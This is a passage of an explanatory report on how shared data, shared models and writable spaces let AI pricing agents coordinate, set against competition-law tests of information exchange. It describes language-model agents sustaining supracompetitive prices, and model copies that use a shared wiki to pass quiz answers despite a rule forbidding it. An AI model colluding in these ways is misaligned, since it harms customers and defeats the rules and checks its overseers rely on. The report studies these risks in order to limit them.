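# Which shared data and training inputs let AI systems coordinate in harmful ways

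## How shared information lets rivals and AI agents coordinate

Information exchange occurs when rivals make commercially relevant information available to one another, directly, through an intermediary or in public. Competition authorities have worried about it for decades because the figures that help a firm plan, or help a customer find a bargain, can also help sellers keep prices up. Firms are now handing pricing and other work to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that act with little supervision. These agents can share information in ways that firms never could, since they may have learned from the same data, run on the same model, or write to the same web page. This raises the questions of which shared inputs let agents coordinate when they ought to act separately, and whether competition law's tests can guide limits on what developers train agents on and what agents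 see while they run. Those tests chiefly consider how recent, detailed and aggregated the information is.

### The Danish concrete prices

A case from the Danish building trade shows the basic mechanism without computers. In the early 1990s, Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete kept their list prices nearly constant but gave individual customers large confidential discounts. The Competition Council, the country's antitrust authority, thought buyers would shop around more if they could see what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and print them, firm by firm, in its newsletter about once a quarter. The newsletter gave each plant's list price, average price and average of the five lowest prices, usually about three months after the sales.

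The council expected prices to fall, but *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices for the two grades of concrete in the newsletter rose by 15–20 percent in less than a year, while general inflation ran at 1–2 percent.

The figures from around Aarhus, Denmark's second city, show the change more clearly than the national average. Early in 1994, prices at the four plants there varied by up to 30 percent around their mean. By late 1995 they varied by only 2–4 percent, and the deepest discounts had disappeared. Most of the price rise, some 20–25 percent, came between April and July 1994. The council had released the January prices on April 8 and the April prices on July 5, so the July prices were the first set by sellers who had had time to study each other's discounts.

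A building boom seems unlikely to explain the rise and convergence in concrete prices. Construction picked up in 1994 and concrete output rose by almost 20 percent, but output stayed below its 1991 level and plants had ample spare capacity. In 1987, when production was more than 50 percent higher than in 1994, they used only about 41 percent of their capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement got cheaper. The evidence is weaker because Albaek and colleagues had no prices for comparison from before January 1994 or from regions that the council left out. Still, while a recovery in demand might raise prices, it would not obviously bring competing plants' prices closer together. By the time the council stopped publishing prices in December 1996, it had noticed that actual prices had moved closer to list prices solely because actual prices had risen.

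### What lasting coordination needs

The newsletter reduced strategic uncertainty, which is a firm's ignorance of what its rival will do next. Two of the Aarhus plants, owned by the country's two largest producers, stood about two kilometres apart. A seller who suspects that the other plant is quietly offering 30 percent off has good reason to offer the same discount. That reason weakens once each seller can read the other's invoices. Economists call the result tacit coordination, which means that firms align their conduct without any agreement or message.

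The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for competition authorities, sets out three conditions for coordination to last. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1964.

- Common understanding. The sellers need roughly the same idea of what price to hold. In Denmark the newsletter gave them a table of going rates.
- Monitoring. Each seller must be able to find out whether another has departed from the coordinated behaviour. When discounts are secret, a plant that loses an order cannot tell whether a rival undercut it or the customer simply put off the job.
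- Credible punishment. A seller tempted to cut its price must expect the others to respond, soon and hard enough to make the cut a mistake. The usual response is to cut prices too.

The concrete makers would have struggled to build such a system themselves. A trade association could have asked its members for their prices, but a firm that gives secret discounts has a strong reason to lie about them. The council collected real invoices, so its figures were reliable enough to act on.

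Openness can also be beneficial. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) describes an economic literature that finds both benefits, such as better planning and better-informed buyers, and harm from higher prices. The OECD expects benefits more often when information reaches people other than competitors, such as customers and investors. The Danish newsletter did reach customers, but prices still rose. The benefits come from reducing uncertainty, and it is hard to reduce buyers' uncertainty about prices without also reducing rivals' uncertainty.

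### A game with four sellers

Economists study the temptation to undercut rivals with a repeated pricing game. Several sellers set their prices at the same time, see the results, and play again, without knowing which round will be the last. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had AI agents play a four-seller version.

Each unit costs 1.00 to make. If the four sellers think only about the current round, they all end up charging 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per round. The 1.33 price is called the competitive price, or one-shot Nash price, because no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. If the four behaved like one company, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. This is the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. Any price that sellers hold above 1.33 is supracompetitive.

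If three sellers keep their price at 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit for that round rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival's falls to 0.08.

Over many rounds, whether undercutting pays depends on how fast the three rivals find out. If they notice immediately and drop to the competitive price, the undercutter has gained 0.14 and then loses 0.12 in each round of the price war, so two rounds wipe out the gain (ignoring any preference for early profits over late ones). If they need three rounds to notice, the undercutter gains 0.42, and the price war must last four rounds to cancel that out. A price war also costs the rivals money, so the threat of a long one is harder to believe. This is the main reason the information's age matters so much. Detail also matters, because the rivals must be able to tell that someone cut a price, and preferably who.

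High prices alone do not prove that sellers are coordinating, because sellers can also charge too much by failing to learn how to price competitively. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, therefore reserve the word collusion for high prices that rest on reward and punishment. In their simulations, simple learning programs that could base their prices on those of the previous round kept prices high and punished cuts. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish cuts, and their prices stayed close to the competitive level.

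To compare markets, researchers place prices on a scale between the two benchmarks:

index = (p − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

Here p is the average price. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. In Lee's market, an average price of 1.69 gives an index of 0.5.

Some papers, including those of Lee and of Calvano and colleagues, use the same formula but compute their main index from profits instead of prices. The two indexes usually move together, but they diverge when sellers charge more than the monopoly price. If all four sellers charged 3.00, the price index would be about 2.3, but the profit index would be about −0.4 because most customers would buy nothing. A profit index near or below zero can therefore mean either low prices or very high ones. When all four of Lee's sellers ran on a small GPT model from OpenAI, they captured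 none of the extra monopoly profit because their prices had drifted above the monopoly level.

### How an AI agent gets its information

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as a large language model run in a loop by surrounding software. The model plans a step, and the software carries it out with the available tools and returns the result to the model, which then plans the next step. Further software can add memory or access to files.

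An AI agent gets information from training data and runtime data. Training data is the large collection of text and other records that developers train the model on before anyone uses it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. The finished model keeps only the training data's effect on its weights, so deleting a file from the collection later does not change the model. Runtime data is everything the agent receives while operating, including its prompt, its memory, its data feeds and the pages it opens. Runtime data can become training data if a company logs what its agents receive and uses the logs to update the model.

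Lee's pricing agents show the difference between data supplied in the prompt and knowledge absorbed in training. Each agent gets a standing instruction to maximise its firm's long-run profit, along with the unit cost and the permitted price range. Every round it also gets two short notes it wrote the round before and a table of the last 20 rounds, with all four firms' prices but only its own sales and profit. The prompt contains nothing about undercutting or coordination, and it does not reveal how demand responds to price. Deleting the rivals' columns from the table would immediately remove the agent's direct means of monitoring them, but not whatever the model had learned about price wars in training. Garra (2026) explains in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that this broad training also makes language models plausible as pricing agents, because firms can use them without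 long practice in a particular market. The simpler programs of Calvano and colleagues typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds.

Agents that work for different firms can come to share information through four channels.

| Channel | Example | Conditions it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Live market data | A feed of rivals' current prices | Monitoring, and punishment, because rivals can respond sooner. A visible going rate also helps common understanding. |
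| Pooled training data | A model trained on several competitors' sales records | Common understanding of how the others price, and some idea of how they respond to a cut. No monitoring of anything that happens after training. |
| A shared model | Competing shops whose agents run on the same vendor's model | Common understanding, and punishment that each side can predict. No monitoring by itself. |
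| Places agents write to | A wiki or a shared folder | All three: an agent can propose a price, report a departure or threaten a response. |

The entry for a shared model is based on Lee's argument that sellers who coordinate silently must arrive at the same price and predict how the others will respond to a cut, and that both are easier when the others make decisions the same way. Lee's experiments only partly support this. A shared model and a price feed also complement each other. Agents that share a model but can't see the market don't know when another agent departs from the common price, while agents with only a price feed must work out for themselves which price to hold. Having both solves both problems, even if each looks harmless when reviewed separately.

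### When coordination does harm

Most coordination between agents is welcome, as when two delivery robots both keep to the right in a corridor. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the usual definition of collusion as a coordinated departure from rules or norms to gain an advantage at the expense of others. This suggests that coordination between agents is harmful when it works against the people they should serve or compete for, such as a shop's customers, or when it breaks a rule that they act separately. The firm that runs a colluding agent may have little reason to step in because, as Reid and colleagues observe, it typically profits at consumers' expense.

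*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people do not want them to. Markets are the standard case, but collusion is also a concern when one AI system checks another's work, because a checker that cooperates with the system it reviews is useless.

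Hammond and colleagues also list reasons collusion between AI systems may not fit the older idea of it. With simple programs, it can be hard to attribute intent. The line between explicit and tacit collusion may blur, because a common cause can lead two agents to act alike without exchanging messages. The agents may also have no conflicting interests to overcome.

An experiment unrelated to pricing has all three features. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave copies of one language model the same four-question quiz. Each copy's private notes held the answers to two of the questions, and the prompt forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's. The answers were random numbers, so no copy could have learned them in training. All the copies could write to one wiki, but it had no search or list of pages, and a copy could read a page only by typing its exact title.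 Two copies could therefore meet only at a Schelling point, an option that separate parties choose without communicating because it stands out to each of them. With two copies, the one that lacked an answer found and used the other's in 17 percent of opportunities, averaged over five models, and larger groups did so more often. Which title stood out depended on the weights and the wording of the prompt, while the answer itself came through the wiki as runtime data.

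Without the rule, passing on answers would be teamwork, as Tan and colleagues point out. The quiz also differs from the concrete market in that no copy gains by undercutting another. This matters when borrowing from competition law, because the copies don't need to monitor or punish each other and only need a common understanding of where to look. An answer on a wiki page also stays useful to later copies as long as the question stays the same, whereas an old price in Denmark would have been little help in catching a plant that had started discounting last week.

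## The tests competition law applies to information exchange

Competition authorities judge an exchange of information by how far it reduces strategic uncertainty between rivals. In the European Union, the legal basis is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements and "concerted practices" (cooperation that falls short of an agreement) that restrict competition. In a June 2026 note to the OECD, the EU explained that firms may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do, but each must decide its conduct independently, without contacts that reveal its intentions to a rival.

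A single message can be enough to establish an infringement. EU courts presume that a firm that receives a rival's sensitive information and stays in the market will take it into account. To rebut the presumption, the firm must publicly distance itself from the exchange or report it to the authorities. It can do so only if someone at the firm knows what it received, which is less certain when an AI agent reads the messages.

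### What authorities look at

The EU's note and the OECD's own background note describe much the same factors.

| Factor | More concern | Less concern | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Prices, quantities, capacity, strategy | Technical and safety matters | Sellers coordinate on prices and output, so they need to know those figures. |
| Age | Future plans, then current data | Old data | Old figures reveal little about a rival's next move and come too late for prompt punishment. |
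| Frequency | Regular updates | A one-off exchange | Regular updates let sellers keep watching each other. |
| Granularity and aggregation | Figures for one firm or product | Figures that combine many firms | Detailed figures show who cut a price. |
| Public availability | Nonpublic data, or data that is costly to collect | Data that anyone can get equally cheaply | Sharing what everyone knows removes little uncertainty. |
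| Recipients | Competitors only | Customers as well | Customers can use the data to find a better deal. |

A dataset can reveal prices even if it isn't labelled as price data. The European Commission (2011), which enforces EU competition law, gave the example of a few luxury hotels that tell each other their occupancy and revenue but not their prices. The hotels can work out each other's prices from these figures. A 200-room hotel that fills 80 percent of its rooms and takes €48,000 in a night is charging an average of €300 a room. That average is more useful to a rival than the published list price because it reflects discounts.

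Firms can collude by coordinating list prices or surcharges, even when customers negotiate the final price. Joseph Harrington and Lixin Ye showed this in 2019, in research that the OECD cites.

Future plans are more sensitive than current prices because a firm can change a plan without losing sales. The European Commission illustrated this with coach companies whose trade association circulates their intended fares to members only. One company announces a rise for next month and waits. If its competitor matches the rise, it goes ahead, and if not, it withdraws the announcement before losing any passengers. The Commission considered this exchange harmful by its nature. It was less concerned about coach companies that put current fares on a free public website. The companies could still use the site to monitor each other, but passengers could buy at those fares and compare them more easily.

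Whether an exchange counts as frequent depends on the market. According to the EU's note to the OECD, some retailers change prices several times a day, while other firms change them only a few times a year. A quarterly exchange might count as frequent among the firms that rarely change prices but not among the retailers. Even so, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 2009 that a single meeting between competitors can amount to a concerted practice.

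Aggregating price data normally makes collusion harder because it hides which seller cut its price, but it offers less protection when there are very few sellers. The European Commission warned that members of a tight and stable oligopoly might see the average price fall, conclude that someone had undercut the others, and all retaliate without knowing who it was.

The public availability test is outdated. In another of the Commission's examples, the four companies that own every petrol station in a large country phone each other with their current prices. The stations display these prices on large roadside boards, but the Commission did not regard the data as genuinely public, because anyone else would have to drive around the country to collect it. Grassani (2010), in *Exchanges of Information and the New Horizontal Guidelines*, noticed the paradox that the exemption mostly covers exchanges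 that competitors have no reason to make, because the information is already equally accessible to everybody.

Automated collection has made the problem worse. According to the OECD, observing rivals' posted prices costs close to nothing. This makes more data "genuinely public" under the Commission's test, but it also lets sellers monitor each other faster. An online price that any shopper can see might therefore pass the test and still help a rival's pricing agent more than a roadside price board helped a petrol company.

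Authorities also look at the market itself. Coordination is easier when there are few sellers with similar products, demand is stable and newcomers find it hard to enter. It is less clear how existing transparency affects the risk. The OECD considers an opaque market riskier, because an exchange there gives firms more new information. In its note to the OECD, the EU takes nearly the opposite view, that removing more uncertainty is more worrying when the market is already transparent. Both can be right, since the last missing figure may be the one that makes coordination possible. It is therefore hard to judge any one data source without knowing what else a firm, or its agent, can see.

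### Fixed thresholds and their decline

Lawyers and software engineers would both find these factors easier to apply with numbers attached. The United States supplied some in the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996). The two agencies share the enforcement of US antitrust law. Statement 6 set out a "safety zone" for written surveys of health care prices or of staff pay. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge a survey that met all of these conditions:

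- A third party manages it, such as a purchaser, a government agency, a consultant, a university or a trade association.
- The data is more than three months old.
- At least five providers contribute to each statistic.
- No provider accounts for more than 25 percent of a statistic, on a weighted basis.
- Recipients cannot work out what any particular provider charges or pays.

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission described these conditions as a balance between providers' need for information to adjust their prices and wages to the market and the risk that a survey could help them settle on a price that suits them all. A survey outside the safety zone was not automatically illegal, and the agencies would generally weigh its harm against its benefits. They considered exchanges of future prices very likely to be anticompetitive.

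The Danish concrete newsletter would have failed these tests because it printed figures plant by plant, though its three-month delay was close to the limit. Averaging the prices around Aarhus would not have been enough, because there were only four plants. The price rises that followed also suggest that a three-month delay was too short for that market.

The safety zone covered only health care, but firms in other industries used it as a guide. The Justice Department withdrew it on February 3, 2023. According to the American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*, the department called the old guidance "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing." The law firm Steptoe warned in *The DOJ Withdraws Three Outdated Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* that the change could affect information sharing and benchmarking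 in every industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also withdrawn the policy statements, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

By 2010, the European Commission had given up its rule of thumb that data about individual firms becomes historic after one year. In that year's guidelines, it wrote that "there is no predetermined threshold when data becomes historic". The OECD reads the guidelines as presuming a one-year threshold, but the figure appears only in a footnote about past decisions, one on British tractor registrations and one on a steel trade association.

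Grassani, a competition lawyer, thought at the time that the guidelines seemed to overturn the one-year rule and would create great uncertainty. An earlier draft included a worked example in which three-year-old prices counted as historic in an industry that renegotiated every three months, but the Commission removed the example from the final version.

The European Commission revised its guidelines in 2023 and kept the market-specific approach. According to the EU's note to the OECD, whether data is historic depends on how often firms in the market negotiate and on the age of the information they normally use for decisions. Data can count as historic if its age is several times the average length of a pricing cycle or contract. Last year's prices may therefore still be sensitive in a market with year-long contracts, while figures from a few months ago may be harmless if sellers set new prices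 every week. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority adopted a similar approach in its 2023 guidance, according to the OECD.

The OECD concluded in 2026 that the older rules of thumb for recognising safe data are "under increasing pressure". Economists have shown that rivals can sometimes learn a lot from combined figures. Software can collect public prices continuously and respond within minutes, so a restriction that once slowed sellers down may no longer do so. The OECD does not think authorities need new theories of harm, because common understanding, monitoring and punishment still explain how coordination works.

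Abandoning fixed numbers makes it harder to restrict what AI agents see. A program can easily reject records less than 90 days old, but somebody has to measure the pricing cycle before the program can reject records less than several cycles old. The cycle may also change when agents start setting the prices.

US firms currently have no replacement for the old numbers. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, and the FTC listed algorithmic pricing and data sharing as possible topics. Comments closed on April 24.

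In July, while the agencies were still revising the guidelines, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts what the guidelines should contain (*The Prompt*, 2026). Several wanted the agencies to restore safe harbours. One asked specifically for Statement 6, which they had relied on for nearly three decades in many industries. Another thought the agencies could do without fixed thresholds for the number of competitors or the age of data, as long as they gave firms clearer standards.

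Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, urged companies to know what data goes into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. A company that follows this advice will have a useful record of its data, but it still won't know how old or aggregated the data has to be.

### How much harm an authority must prove

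The same factors affect how much evidence an authority needs. EU law distinguishes restrictions of competition "by object" from restrictions "by effect". An exchange restricts competition by object if its content, aims and context show that it is harmful enough by its nature. The authority then doesn't have to prove that the exchange affected the market. Otherwise the authority must show actual or likely effects on something such as price, output or quality, compared with what would have happened without the exchange.

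Firms can still defend a restriction by showing that its benefits outweigh the harm and that less restrictive means could not have achieved those benefits. In its note to the OECD, the EU considers this defence unlikely to succeed for restrictions by object.

US courts generally assess a standalone information exchange under the "rule of reason", examining the facts of the case to decide whether the exchange tends to harm competition. They treat price fixing as illegal per se, without such an inquiry, and an information exchange can be evidence of it. The OECD adds that the Justice Department has argued in recent court filings that an exchange can break the law even without proof of a separate agreement to fix prices.

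Three European cases show how much the choice of approach matters.

**Portuguese banks.** In 2019 Portugal's competition authority fined 14 banks €225 million for exchanging confidential information over many years. The banks had shared risk variables, each bank's lending figures and their credit spreads (the margin a bank adds to a benchmark interest rate), including some spreads they planned to charge in future. The authority treated the exchange as a restriction by object, although it did not accuse the banks of agreeing on prices or dividing up the market.

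When the banks appealed, a Portuguese court asked the Court of Justice whether an exchange could break the law by itself. The Court held in July 2024 that it could, if the exchange was capable of removing uncertainty about what competitors would do. Future spreads were strategic because banks compete on them. The authority's approach succeeded because the data was confidential, identified individual banks and concerned the future. The Court only interpreted the law for the Portuguese judges and did not decide whether the banks should pay.

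Norway's three large grocery groups, Coop, NorgesGruppen and Rema, employed "price hunters" who collected large numbers of rivals' prices several times a day. The prices were current and covered individual products, but any shopper could see them, and the grocers argued that this made the exchange harmless.

The competition authority relied on effects instead. It found that a chain had less reason to cut a price if its rivals could match the cut within hours, before it had won many customers. Raising a price also became less risky, because rivals could match the increase just as quickly. The four-seller game works the same way. The authority fined the groups 4.9 billion kroner in 2024, and an appeals tribunal upheld the decision.

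In 2019 Spain's competition authority found that Philip Morris, Altadis and JTI had unlawfully exchanged cigarette sales data through Logista, the dominant tobacco wholesaler. Logista gave the manufacturers daily figures for deliveries to retailers in each province, almost in real time. The authority argued that this reduced strategic uncertainty and helped the manufacturers coordinate tacitly.

Spain's National Court annulled the decision in 2025. As the OECD explains, the authority had not shown how the market would have developed without the data. The timing also did not fit the authority's account, because the exchange had existed since the late 1990s but the alleged effects began only in 2008. Some of these effects appeared even where access to the data had ended, and they did not appear for other tobacco products the service covered. The court also thought that daily deliveries by province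 were mainly useful for logistics and revealed little about how the manufacturers competed.

The six factors are more useful for finding exchanges that deserve a closer look than for proving harm. Judged by them, the Spanish data looks at least as worrying as the Norwegian data. It was recent and detailed, and manufacturers got it through a private service, whereas any Norwegian shopper could read the prices on the shelves. The difference was that the Norwegian authority could explain how the information changed a seller's decision to cut a price.

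AI agents may make part of that proof easier. A researcher can run the same simulated market with and without a data source, and so directly make the comparison that the Spanish court found missing. The result would still depend on how realistic the simulation is, and a court might reasonably doubt that simulated customers behave like real ones.

### Exchange through an intermediary or a common tool

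Logista's role shows that competitors can exchange information without contacting each other directly. The European Commission counts exchanges through a service provider, platform, online tool or algorithm as information exchange. Lawyers call an arrangement "hub-and-spoke" when a third party, the hub, passes information between competitors, the spokes.

An intermediary can also make an exchange safer, depending on what it does. The 1996 safety zone required a third party to run each survey, and the Commission suggests that firms use a trustee who combines their data before anyone else sees it. But the OECD warns that an intermediary can make information more useful for coordination by standardising it and sending it out regularly, which makes rivals easier to compare.

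Liability depends largely on what each party knew or could have foreseen. According to the EU's note to the OECD, a firm that gives sensitive information to a third party can be liable if it agreed or intended that its competitors would receive it, or if it could reasonably have foreseen this and accepted the risk. A competitor that receives the information can be liable if it knew of the anticompetitive aim and meant to contribute to it. The third party can also be liable, even if it does not compete in the market.

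The Court of Justice applied similar reasoning in a 2016 case about Eturas, an online booking system for travel agencies. The operator sent the agencies a message announcing a 3 percent cap on discounts, then changed the system to help enforce it. The Court held that agencies that knew of the message and did not publicly distance themselves from it could be part of a concerted practice, but that the technical cap alone did not prove an agency had taken part.

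Firms are liable for decisions they leave to software. The European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction or control. An investigator may still struggle to show what the firm knew about the data behind an unlawful price.

According to the OECD, a common pricing tool can align competitors through code, by applying the same or coordinated pricing logic for all of them, or through data, by using a shared pool of their information to set prices. Either can support a hub-and-spoke case if the firms know, or should know, that they are relying on a common solution to reduce competition. The Justice Department alleged both kinds of alignment in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords.

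The traditional tests of age and aggregation can restrict a shared pool of data, but they don't cover two shops whose pricing tools follow the same rule and see only their own shop's records, because no information passes between the shops. A trained model can combine shared data with a shared rule. If a developer trains it on several competitors' records, every firm that uses the model gets the same pricing logic, drawn from all those records.

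## How old the data is

In the four-seller game, undercutting was more profitable the longer rivals took to notice. If rivals rely on figures that are three months old, an undercutter has at least three months of extra profit before a price war can start. Whether that makes undercutting worthwhile depends on the profits at stake and how much the seller values future profits.

### The longest delay that coordination can survive

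Suppose a seller earns C per period while everyone coordinates, D while it undercuts the others, and N once everyone competes. D is the largest and N the smallest. The seller values a dollar of next period's profit at d dollars today, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A patient seller has a d close to 1.

If the rivals take k periods to detect the cut and respond, the undercutter earns D for k periods and N in every period after that. The two choices are then worth:

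coordinating = C / (1 − d)

undercutting = [D(1 − d^k) + N d^k] / (1 − d)

Coordinating is at least as good as undercutting when

d^k ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

A longer delay makes the left side smaller, so the condition fails once k is large enough. If D = 15, C = 12 and N = 10, the right side is 3/5, or 0.6. When d is 0.99, coordination is possible with a delay of up to 50 periods (0.99^50 is 0.605, and 0.99^51 is 0.599). When d is 0.9, the limit is four periods (0.9^4 is 0.656, and 0.9^5 is 0.590). The profits are the same in both cases, but the more patient sellers can tolerate a delay about twelve times as long. The profits in Lee's four-seller game give a similar threshold of about 0.54.

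*Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2021) applies a fuller version of this model to the vitamin cartels of the 1990s, in which the Swiss drug company Roche and 20 other makers rigged the markets for 16 groups of products. The managers responsible for each vitamin met every three months and checked each other's reported sales against government trade statistics. The statistics were revealing because each firm made a given vitamin at only one or two plants, usually in its home country.

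With a three-month delay and a discount factor of about 0.8 a year, the model matches what happened. The vitamin C cartel's incentive to continue disappears around 1995, when that cartel collapsed, while the cartels in vitamins A and E and beta carotene remain stable until the US government prosecuted them in 1999. Shortening the delay to one month strengthens the incentive to collude only slightly, but a 12-month delay makes collusion unsustainable. How quickly governments published trade figures therefore had some influence on the cartels' stability.

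The simple formula assumes that profits stay constant, that nobody knows when the game will end, and that rivals are certain to detect a price cut after k periods and then compete forever. In practice, a seller may suspect a price cut as soon as its own sales drop, so k can be smaller than the age of the data. A temporary price war is a weaker threat than a permanent one, which shortens the delay that sellers can tolerate. A growing market lengthens that delay, because sellers have more future profit to lose.

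Sellers could also threaten something worse than ordinary competition, such as selling at a loss for a time. In *Collusion sustainability with optimal punishments and detection lags*, Ciarreta and Gutiérrez-Hita studied the most effective punishments available to firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, and found that even these fail to restore cooperation as the detection delay grows.

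### Decision periods and calendar time

The formula expresses delay in periods, but a legal rule or a data filter expresses it in days. Converting between them requires knowing how often the sellers set prices and whether their patience is measured per decision or over calendar time. The table uses the same profits as before (15, 12 and 10) and shows the longest delay at which coordination could continue.

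| Time between price decisions | d = 0.99 per decision | d = 0.9 per decision | d = 0.8 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 12.5 years | 1 year | About 27 months |
| One week | 50 weeks | 4 weeks | About 27 months |
| Five minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes | 20 minutes | About 27 months |

The last column doesn't change because a firm that reprices more often does not necessarily value next year's profits less. A month-long delay therefore won't necessarily defeat a fast pricing agent, even if the agent makes thousands of decisions in that time. If the agent values future profits as its owner does, it might tolerate the delay as well as a human manager would. The delay a cartel can survive also depends on its profits. At the same yearly discount factor, the vitamin cartels could not have survived even a 12-month delay.

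It is hard to say which column describes an AI agent. The developer of a simple learning program usually sets a discount factor per round. Lee's language-model agents have only an instruction to maximise long-run profit, and their 20-round table would cover 100 minutes if each round lasted five minutes. If data about rivals arrived more than 100 minutes late, the agents could no longer compare a rival's price with their own sales in the same round. An agent with a patient owner might therefore behave impatiently because its memory is limited.

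Whether a delay has any effect also depends on the time between decisions. Suppose competing suppliers negotiate all their contracts each January. If they receive January's prices in April, they still have them nine months before they can act on them, so the delay does not protect a supplier that undercut the others. In the vitamin trade, where a typical contract lasted three months, a one-month delay would often have had little effect for the same reason.

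An agent that reprices every five minutes makes 8,640 decisions in a 30-day month. With a live feed, it can respond to a rival's price cut almost at once. If rivals could learn of a cut only from data released a month late, that delay would make up nearly all the time the undercutter has before they respond. This supports the European Commission's practice of judging the data's age against the pricing cycle, but with a five-minute cycle, data would become historic within an hour. For fast agents, the length of the cycle is a poor guide unless someone also tests how long the data can be delayed before the agents stop coordinating.

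### Prices for sales still to come

The detection formula concerns what a rival has already done, but a firm that learns a rival's price before customers can buy at it doesn't have to wait to detect a change. *The Anticompetitiveness of a Private Information Exchange of Prices* (Harrington, 2022) showed that privately sharing such prices can raise them without the usual monitoring and punishment. The motivating case was a cartel of European truck makers, whose executives met and shared list prices that customers did not see. Harrington worked as an expert for the plaintiffs in lawsuits over that cartel.

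The same profits illustrate the mechanism. Two firms each choose a high or a low price. Each earns 12 if both choose high and 10 if both choose low. If they choose differently, the low-priced firm earns 15 and the high-priced firm earns, say, 5. Without any exchange, both choose low, because a low price earns more whatever the other firm does.

Now suppose the firms show each other their prices before anyone buys, and each can then change its price at a cost of 4, which represents an executive's trouble in reconvening a pricing committee or overruling the sales department. If both start high, neither switches, because undercutting would earn 15 − 4 = 11 instead of 12. If one starts low and the other high, the second firm lowers its price too, because 10 − 4 = 6 is better than 5. The firm that started low then earns 10 instead of 15, so it would do better to start high and earn 12.

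In this example, the mechanism works only if the cost of changing a price is between 3 and 5. If changes are cheaper, each firm undercuts after seeing the other's high price. If they are more expensive, a firm can start low without worrying that its rival will follow. Both firms might also start low, since that remains an equilibrium. When firms can choose from a full range of prices, a small cost of changing them also raises prices, but only a little.

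This makes the theory hard to apply to automated pricing. Harrington says that it may not apply where an algorithm sets prices, because an executive could find it too hard to intervene. The theory also fits poorly when an AI agent can change its own price freely, because sharing a price then hardly commits the agent to anything. It would fit better if the agent needed a manager's approval to change a price it had already shared.

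Harrington proposes banning competitors from privately communicating prices relevant to transactions that have not yet occurred. A data filter should therefore measure a price's age from the last sale to which the price applies. Some firms set their list prices once a year, so a price from January may still apply in November. A filter that accepts any record more than 90 days old would let that price through from April onwards, although it still reveals what the rival will charge.

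List prices can also raise what customers pay by making them bargain less hard. Harrington and Ye (2019), in *Collusion Through Coordination of Announcements*, modelled a market in which buyers don't know the sellers' costs and use list prices to judge them. When sellers agree to announce high list prices, buyers conclude that costs are probably high and become willing to accept a worse deal. Buyers know the sellers may be colluding, but can't be sure. In the model, the sellers make the same offers as they would under competition, so the whole effect comes from the buyers' behaviour.

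Surcharges can work the same way. Harrington and Ye describe how more than 40 air cargo companies agreed to coordinate fuel surcharges from late 1999 to early 2006. The surcharge rose from as little as four cents per kilogram to 72 cents, and the companies later paid customers more than $1.2 billion in damages. Delaying data about final prices would do little to stop this kind of collusion, because the sellers only need to check that everyone has announced the agreed surcharge.

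### Early reports and late proof

Sellers may also get around a delay by telling each other their sales before reliable figures come out. In several cartels, these figures took about a year to arrive, but members exchanged their own reports every week or month. The American company ADM, for example, reported its citric acid sales to a trade association every month, and Swiss accountants audited the figures once a year. It is puzzling that anyone found the monthly reports useful, since a firm secretly undercutting the others could also lie about its sales.

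*Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2020) explains this with a model of at least three sellers who cannot see each other's prices. Accurate sales figures arrive one period late. Customers sometimes all favour one seller by chance, and sometimes nobody buys anything, so an unusual sales figure does not prove that anyone cheated. A seller that gets lucky must later let the others sell so that they all share the market evenly.

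Without early reports, a seller that took the whole market in period 1 may not know it until the official figures arrive in period 2. The other sellers can't expect it to step back until period 3, and they find out whether it did at the end of period 4. A seller that was really undercutting them can profit for up to four periods.

With early reports, everyone knows the market shares at the end of period 1. The lucky seller must step back in period 2, and the others can check at the end of period 3 whether it did. If it lied in its report, the others find out even sooner from the official figures. An undercutter therefore normally has at most three periods of extra profit. Cutting that time by one period can be enough to sustain coordination. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.7 in the earlier formula, coordination survives three periods of extra profit but not four.

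The result holds only for some parameter values, and only if sellers use symmetric strategies and don't compensate each other. Still, it shows a weakness in rules based only on the data's age. Spector warns that exchanging verifiable sales data can help collusion even after a long delay if firms also talk to each other earlier, because the late figures discourage them from lying. A year-old sales feed could have the same effect on AI agents that can message each other. The late figures don't have to identify the firms, since a market-wide total would reveal that someone had lied.

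### What sellers can still learn from old data

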